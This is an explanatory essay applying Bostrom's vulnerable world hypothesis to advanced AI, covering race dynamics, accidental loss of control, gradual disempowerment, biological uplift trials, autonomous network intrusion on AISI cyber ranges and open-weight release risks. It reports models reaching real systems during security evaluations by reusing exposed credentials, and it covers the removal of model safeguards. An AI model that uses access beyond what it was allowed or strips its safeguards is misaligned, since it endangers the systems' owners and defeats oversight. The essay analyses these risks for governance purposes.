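# Advanced AI as a "Black Ball": The Vulnerable World Hypothesis in AI Safety and Governance

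## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the ways AI could fit it

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization the default outcome, unless the world gets far better at policing individuals and at settling conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and introduced its vocabulary in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Writers on AI risk have since used his terms to ask whether advanced AI is a technology that would have this effect.

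Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some gray (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", a scenario in which glass, metal and a battery, arranged correctly, are enough to make an atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult to produce. In the scenario, secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could rid the world of glass and metal. Out of billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity.

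Stated more exactly, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, so long as the world has not moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- limited preventive policing, so that states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups before they act;
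- limited global governance, so that states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their security is at stake;
- a wide, recognizably human range of motives, including those of an "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

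Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type-1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, as with easy nukes.
- **Type-2a:** a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do what causes or risks it. The example is a "safe first strike", where whichever nuclear power attacks first survives.
- **Type-2b:** very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
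- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates by accident, as if a physics experiment turned the planet into strange matter.

Stabilization means changing the default condition enough to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. Bostrom considers four routes: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two and concludes that general protection needs both policing and governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

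### AI in the 2019 paper

AI has a small part in the paper. After the imaginary easy nukes, Bostrom turns to Type-1 dangers that might really arise, mainly from biotechnology. He argues that if a semi-skilled team of five could make a pathogen in a year, and one release of it would kill billions, some group would probably destroy civilization within a few years. AI comes up mostly in cases where the danger comes from powerful actors. Bostrom lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and drone swarms as a possible source of a "safe first strike" black ball. In note 29, he treats a race to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task) as a real-world version of Type-2a.

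Bostrom makes similar points in two less familiar notes. In one, he observes that advances in AI, remote sensing and drones already threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. In the other, he imagines a ruler with an AI police force and robot workers, who could kill much of the population without facing revolt or economic collapse. He adds that the same machines would usually give such a ruler less reason to do so.

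The claim that AI gives individuals the means of mass destruction now dominates arguments about biological and cyber misuse, but it is largely a later application of the hypothesis. The concern about AI in the 2019 paper is much closer to a concern about racing.

### Racing as a Type-2a vulnerability

A race can meet the definition of Type-2a even if no developer wants a disaster, because Bostrom counts the risk it imposes on everyone else as a harm. He illustrates this with a variant of a real episode. Manhattan Project physicists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler might not, and going ahead out of that fear would have put everyone else at risk. In the AI version,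 a leading developer must either launch before its system is safe or give up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s; otherwise everyone suffers the disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between the teams.

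When all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ with safety s, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e (or full safety, if its lead is larger than e). Between complete enemies, where e = 1, this maximum equals Δ.

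Extra competitors shrink that lead. With n teams, the expected gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). For complete enemies and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is therefore two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. The paper finds more generally that enmity and additional teams can raise the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information also raises it, because teams behave more cautiously when they know less about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

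The game shows that a race can produce a disaster that every participant would have given something up to avoid, which is what a Type-2a vulnerability requires. Its probabilities are not forecasts, because it assumes that there is one round and one winner, that the teams cannot make agreements, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next Claude model (the first, largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects. In a passage reproduced on the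 forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay looks a lot like a leader using part of a short lead to work on safety.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research and development continue while pretraining waits. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would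 postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions from the group's own model. They measure only lost time and leave out any progress Anthropic makes on security and alignment during the six weeks, which was the delay's stated purpose.

Still, the estimate fits Bostrom's remark that one actor's unilateral caution "may not help much" against a Type-2a vulnerability. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, explained why a worried developer might keep going. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though a 20% chance of catastrophe is appalling. It might be better than either option for every developer to slow down, but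 no single company can make that happen.

Amodei (2026) accepts part of this picture, writing in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks more acute. But he thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. The 2016 game leaves out this effect because safety in it only reduces speed. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own firm's hiring, and it concerns practices that help a company recruit, so it is weak evidence about safety measures that would make a company lose its lead.

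Amodei and Lifland disagree more sharply about other countries. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland answers that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. On this point the AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom, who in 2019 proposed global governance as the remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities.

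A race gives powerful actors the incentive, but VWH also requires that devastation be extremely likely, and that condition remains unmet. RogerDearnaley puts Amodei's published estimates of doom at around 15–25%, which would be intolerable by any ordinary standard but still falls short of "extremely likely". Repetition could make devastation much more likely, since a 5% risk taken independently twenty times leaves only a 36% chance of avoiding it. This would matter if each new generation of models carried a new, independent risk, but much less if the danger is concentrated in a single transition.

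### Accidents that coordination would not prevent

An AI system could also escape control or pursue harmful goals because its makers missed a flaw. Under Bostrom's definition, this is a Type-0 vulnerability only if the disaster comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. That means the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

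Two accidents with the same flaw and the same damage can therefore fall under different types. The vulnerability is Type-0 if the developers would still have launched the system, having tested it and found nothing wrong, even when an enforceable agreement among all leading developers and governments let them wait as long as they liked. It is Type-2a if they would have waited under such an agreement and launched only because a rival was close behind.

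For AI, the result of this test depends on what developers believe. Amodei thinks that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If all the major developers sincerely held that view and were wrong, the result would be close to Type-0. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. A developer that shared this doubt and launched anyway would be in a Type-2a situation.

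Another difficulty with the Type-0 reading is that the risk is hardly hidden, since AI companies often discuss misalignment in public. A particular flaw could still stay hidden. Bostrom's own precedent is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers knew that bombs were dangerous, but they expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Competition also affects how hard anyone looks for such a flaw. If a race cuts testing from a year to a month, the developers' ignorance is partly a result of the race, and a pure Type-0 case becomes difficult to find.

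The two types call for different remedies. An international agreement that ends the race removes the Type-2a problem. It helps with a true Type-0 flaw only if the parties use the extra time to find the flaw, since a world government could make the same mistake as a company. More caution by the leading developer could also help, but Bostrom points out that this is true only if less careful actors do not rush to follow.

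### Many small delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could irreversibly lose control over the future without a launch decision or a sudden takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI weakens that dependence as it gradually replaces people. A firm replaces staff because its competitors have, or a ministry hands decisions to a system that makes them faster, and each loss of human influence makes the next harder to resist.

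This resembles Type-2b, although Kulveit and colleagues do not use that label, which is inferred here from Bostrom's definition. The incentives fit well. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people would take an action that is ruinous in aggregate for a private gain of perhaps less than 1% of annual income, and a firm could easily save more than that by replacing labor with AI.

The harm from gradual disempowerment fits the hypothesis less well. People could lose nearly all their influence while GDP rises and nobody dies, which would fall far short of the threshold for civilizational devastation. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which includes permanently blighting humanity's future potential. Gradual disempowerment belongs under that version, unless it later leads to mass deaths or economic collapse. Bostrom's relatively relaxed view of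 enforcement in Type-2b cases is also a poor fit for gradual disempowerment. Governments can hold polluters to account after the fact because emissions take time to build up, but after a gradual loss of influence, the people responsible for enforcement might no longer be able to do it.

### Nielsen's "recipes for ruin"

In the readings so far, AI is itself the dangerous technology. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, is more worried about what AI will discover. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways of causing catastrophic damage. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) specifies that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow such a recipe cheaply. In Bostrom's terms, these recipes are Type-1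 black balls, and superintelligence would draw balls from the urn faster.

Nielsen (2025) gives the full argument in *ASI existential risk* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that deep understanding of nature is unavoidably dual-use. Quantum mechanics gave the world semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that speeds up science will speed up both kinds of result, and may make discoveries that people would have taken centuries to make or never made at all. Safeguards on one system do not solve this, because militaries, open-source groups and others will build or modify systems without them. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is also a clear engineering target, while an aligned system needs guardrails whose content people dispute.

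Nielsen concludes from this that alignment brings superintelligence closer, because it makes AI more useful and more acceptable to customers and governments, which attracts money. Many alignment researchers dislike this conclusion. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market and, in his account, helped set off the race. He grants that alignment reduces certain risks, but argues that controlling a system doesn't make people safe from the power it confers, since an obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served a doomsday cult.

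One step in the argument for this conclusion is weak. One alignment method helped sell one product, but we can't infer from this how much later superintelligence would arrive without alignment research, or whether companies would ship less controllable systems instead. The central claim, that aligning single systems leaves the larger danger in place, does not depend on that step. Two replies challenge this claim more directly.

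A well-aligned superintelligence could refuse to do dangerous research, or could stop others from doing it. People have sometimes recognized such dangers early. For example, scientists working toward mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize) publicly abandoned the work once they understood the risk. A superintelligence ought to be better at foreseeing such dangers.

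Refusal by aligned systems works only while every sufficiently capable system refuses, and Nielsen expects proliferation to end that. Prevention is a stronger reply, because one aligned system with a large enough advantage could block the rest. But a system able to police every laboratory and data center on Earth would amount to preventive policing and global governance on a scale that has never existed. Bostrom allows that a single dominant power could, in theory, stabilize the world this way. So prevention can succeed, but only by ending the semi-anarchic default condition, which is what VWH says is necessary. More modestly, aligned systems that get there first could provide more time and help build defenses, if their owners choose to use them for that.

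The other reply is that institutions adapt as smaller problems appear. Nielsen calls it the best skeptical response, and past cases support it well. Governments dealt with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, and non-proliferation has kept the number of nuclear powers below ten. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) adds the example of fire. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, changing buildings, materials and institutions rather than trying to make matches "safe".

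Adaptation requires time and warnings, and Nielsen argues that superintelligence may provide too little of either. Society-wide defenses develop only as fast as institutions can act, and attacks can be much simpler than the defenses against them. Bostrom similarly notes that the superpowers achieved only limited nuclear disarmament after decades of effort, even though everyone accepted that the threat was real, whereas a Type-1 discovery published online might leave only days or hours to respond.

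The dispute then depends on how fast discovery would go. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen concedes that science depends on observation and experiment as well as intelligence, and that some of these bottlenecks would survive superintelligence. If slow experiments set the pace, dangerous capabilities would arrive in stages and institutions would have something to react to. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, but presents this as a belief, not a measurement. No one can settle the matter with an example, because any recipe that a person can already describe did not need a superintelligence to find it.

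Nielsen's more recent *Which Future?* stretches the idea further by describing superintelligence itself as "a kind of recipe for ruin", with loss of control as a special case. This fits poorly with his earlier definition of a recipe for ruin as something a small group can carry out with ordinary resources, since building frontier AI takes vast data centers and some of the world's richest companies. More usefully, the essay proposes asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with the technologies and institutions it then has, instead of whether it is vulnerable. There is already evidence on that question, mostly from biology and cybersecurity.

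## Whether AI makes mass attacks easy: biology and cyberattacks

The more harm one attack does, the less easy attacks have to be to create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom calls his case of the five-person pathogen team "moderately easy bio-doom", and it counts because only one group has to succeed. In his "moderately easy nukes" case, the same effort produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape attack, so this might not count as a civilizational vulnerability.

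### The arithmetic of a Type-1 vulnerability

The expected number of successful attacks over some period, say a decade, is

λ = N × r × c × s

where N is the population, r is the share of people motivated to attack, c is the share able to, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attacks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−λ).

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is motivated to attack, there are 8,000 would-be attackers. Each attacker with the ability to carry out an attack has a 10% chance of success.

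| Share able to attack (c) | Expected successes (λ) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 99.97% |

Nobody in this example becomes more malicious. The risk goes from remote to nearly certain only because ability spreads.

Modest help to people who are already capable of an attack matters much less. If c stays at 1 in 100,000 and AI triples each attacker's chance of success, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to about 2.4%, which is worse but still far from "extremely likely". From a low base, AI creates a Type-1 vulnerability mainly by making attacks possible for large numbers of people who previously couldn't carry them out.

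The last column also matters only if a single success is devastating. If it would take a hundred successes to devastate civilization, λ would have to be around a hundred or more, far above 8. This is the trade-off Bostrom describes between how easy an attack is and how destructive it is.

Real attacks would not be fully independent. One attack might inspire others, as Bostrom expects after a first homemade nuclear bomb, or it might frighten governments into preventing the next. Attackers also face the same defenses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some safeguard stops every attacker, and that λ is 16 if it fails. The average is still 8, but the chance of at least one success falls from 99.97% to about 50%.

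### Ability and motive

Multiplying r by c assumes that people who want to commit mass murder are as likely as anyone else to have the skills for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that they may have been less likely than others to have those skills. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, and a promising career to lose. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent.

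Amodei worries that AI breaks this link. He imagines a model guiding an ordinary person through a long process over weeks or months, fixing problems along the way as technical support does. A "disturbed loner" would then have a virologist's ability without the temperament that usually comes with it.

If would-be attackers have so far been ten times less likely than other people to have the necessary skills, the starting value of λ in the example is 0.0008, not 0.008. An AI that made 1 in 100 people capable regardless of character would then raise λ to 8, a ten-thousandfold increase rather than a thousandfold one.

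The evidence that ability and motive are negatively correlated is weak, though. Few virologists have attempted mass murder, but there are so few virologists that this would be likely even without a correlation. Amodei says only that the two "may even be" negatively correlated. His argument requires only the weaker and more plausible claim that some people want to kill on a huge scale and currently lack only the skill. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them.

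Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out a biological attack may not choose to. A pathogen may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of careful work. If so, their impatience would still prevent some attacks after AI had removed the need for expertise. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He would bet against biological attacks happening the moment they become widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

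The attack Amodei fears is also smaller than the one VWH requires. He writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", while Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. An attack that killed five million would be the deadliest terrorist attack in history, but its death toll would be less than 1/200 of that threshold, so it would qualify only if it also wrecked the world economy for a decade. The biological case for a black ball therefore needs either many such attacks or a much worse pathogen. Amodei's candidate for something much worse is mirror life, but in January he thought that helping to create it would take a model far more capable than any that existed then.

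### What AI adds in biology

Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested "substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its safety policy. By January 2026 he thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon.

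The largest public test of this kind of claim in a physical laboratory gave a less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) turned off. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory, and no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

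The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). No individual task showed a statistically significant difference either. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (meaning AI lowers success) to 2.6.

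So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore compatible with the lower end of Anthropic's estimate. It does count against a dramatic effect, in which ordinary people given a 2025 chatbot perform like trained virologists, because the trial would almost certainly have detected an effect large enough for 40% of the AI group to finish.

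This study is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and they got access to GPT-5 only in August. They were also not very good at using the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models or more practiced users could produce a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

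### Whether hands, materials and equipment still protect us

People who doubt that AI raises biological risk often argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Making a weapon also takes hands-on skill, the right materials and a working laboratory, and a chatbot provides none of these.

Suppose that in the illustrative example 1 in 100 would-be attackers has the knowledge and, independently, 1 in 1,000 has everything else an attack requires. Together these give the starting figure of 1 in 100,000. An AI that supplied all the knowledge would raise c to at most 1 in 1,000. The remaining obstacles would keep the chance of an attack well below 99.97%, but it would still be 55%. Physical obstacles therefore limit how much AI can add to the risk. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how rare the other requirements are, which nobody has measured well.

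The trial gives mixed evidence on hands-on skill. More than half of the participants without AI learned cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many more participants failed at molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Part of the difficulty there was intellectual rather than manual, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. According to Hong and colleagues, newer AI systems built for biology make fewer of these errors, so some of the apparent lack of practical skill may disappear as models improve.

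More surprisingly, 5 of the 76 novices without AI completed the core tasks. This suggests that the difficulty of getting a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, is an important part of what stops people. The trial also simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project, so the result does not mean that one novice in fifteen could make a dangerous virus.

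The barrier around materials currently looks weak, which makes the objection less reassuring for now. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he notes that no US federal rule requires them to screen orders. Governments could strengthen the barrier by requiring screening, without having to control AI.

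### How well AI can attack computer networks

The cyber evidence is newer and points to much larger gains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

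AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 at about $429. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

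The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform like this. No security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they started like an attacker who already has a foothold, though they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test shows that these models can find their own way through a fairly well-built network once they are partly inside, but not that they would have got in from the outside or escaped notice. AISI nonetheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do.

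AI models have been less successful in tests on real products. The security company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

Skill at finding software flaws in practice is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and found a real jump in writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The gain in discovering flaws was unclear. Reports of new flaws surged after Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations to secure their software, but spending on the search also surged, and an older model would have found more flaws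 too with a large enough budget.

In the spring, sceptics could also point out that people still had to do much of the work. Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that early users of Mythos and similar models stressed the need for human direction. Zero Energy has weakened that argument considerably, at least for networks nobody is defending in real time.

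Actual attacks have risen more slowly than test scores. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) links this rise to the spread of hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. So far AI seems to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which raises c for ordinary hacking but is little evidence about mass destruction.

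### Whether cyberattacks could devastate civilization

One broken network falls far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

Cyberattacks are therefore closer to "moderately easy nukes" than to "bio-doom". Each attack does limited harm, so devastation would take a vast number of successful attacks. Price is no longer much of an obstacle to that, since at $168 per run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts of the kind AISI tested. Many organizations also run the same software, so one unknown flaw could expose thousands of them at once.

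But shared software also lets defenders fix the same flaw everywhere, and AI is already helping them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A pathogen keeps spreading after its release, whereas a company hit by a cyberattack can disconnect its machines, restore its data from backups and start again. To keep the world economy at half its size for ten years, attackers would have to keep destroying systems faster than everyone else could rebuild them, while defenders learned from each attack.

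Recovery is not always quick, and patches only help organizations that install them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after Zero Energy the NCSC urged organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Many organizations take much longer. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. The most worrying targets are power, water and other physical systems, where an attack might break equipment that takes months to replace. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. A long blackout across several countries could kill a great many people, but it would have to spread much further and last much longer to reach the threshold.

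Motive matters for cyberattacks too. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it makes them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want a ransom and most spies want continuing access, and both depend on victims whose systems still work. The number of capable hackers is therefore a poor guide to the number who would try to bring down civilization. The formula also doesn't cover accidents, which require no motive. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

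Cyberattacks look more dangerous when they are used to steal something that could cause greater harm. An intruder might steal research on dangerous pathogens, or copy the trained parameters of an advanced AI model and run it without the developer's safeguards. One stolen model could give many other people abilities the developer had tried to withhold.

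## Keeping dangerous AI from spreading: open weights, nonproliferation and control of computing power

A stolen model spreads in the same way as one its developer gave away, because anyone who has the file can copy it. According to Bostrom, limiting access works well against the spread of a dangerous technology if it depends on something scarce, such as fissile material, but fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his "easy nukes" scenario.

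AI falls on both sides of this test. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. Running the model takes more hardware than copying it but far less than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. That is too much for a laptop's memory, but it fits on a single server with eight data-center chips, which people can rent. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without large numbers of scarce chips.

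### Whether to release the most capable weights

A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options for good. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that users can cheaply remove built-in safeguards, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

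A single developer can also make a dangerous capability public even if every other developer withholds it. Özcan and colleagues point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a similar one after minimal testing. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom describes the same problem in his "easy nukes" scenario, where a single physicist who disagrees with keeping the discovery secret can reveal it.

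The main reply is that much of what an open model provides is available anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools and information already allow. An analyst using their framework picks a specific threat, assesses the existing risk and defenses, and then looks for evidence of how much risk open models add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. They applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

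The framework keeps people from blaming AI for information already in textbooks, but its baseline shifts with every release. If each new open model made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, a reviewer could reasonably approve each model. Yet after 20 releases, an attack that started with a low chance of success would be almost seven times as likely to work.

OpenAI reasoned partly in this way when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained the model to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it did at most slightly better than existing open models. These results are a good reason to think this release added little risk, but they don't measure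 the total risk from a long series of such releases.

Open weights also have benefits that count against restricting them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if only a few companies have the weights, only their employees can do safety research that requires deep access to a model. Dependence on a few models also concentrates power in the companies that own them and creates shared weaknesses, as when worms spread through computers that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows.

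Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people the market would not otherwise serve, such as farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. The model they use is small enough to fit on the phone, so restricting the weights of the most capable models would not affect it. The arguments for open weights based on research and concentrated power are harder to answer, because they also apply to the most capable models.

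### Safer ways to release a model

Much of this dispute would disappear if safeguards could survive further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues made some progress on this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about dangerous biology from their models' training data, so that the models never learned the material, rather than training them to refuse dangerous questions. The models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. Removing the documents did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

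However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Filtering looks even less promising against hacking, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one.

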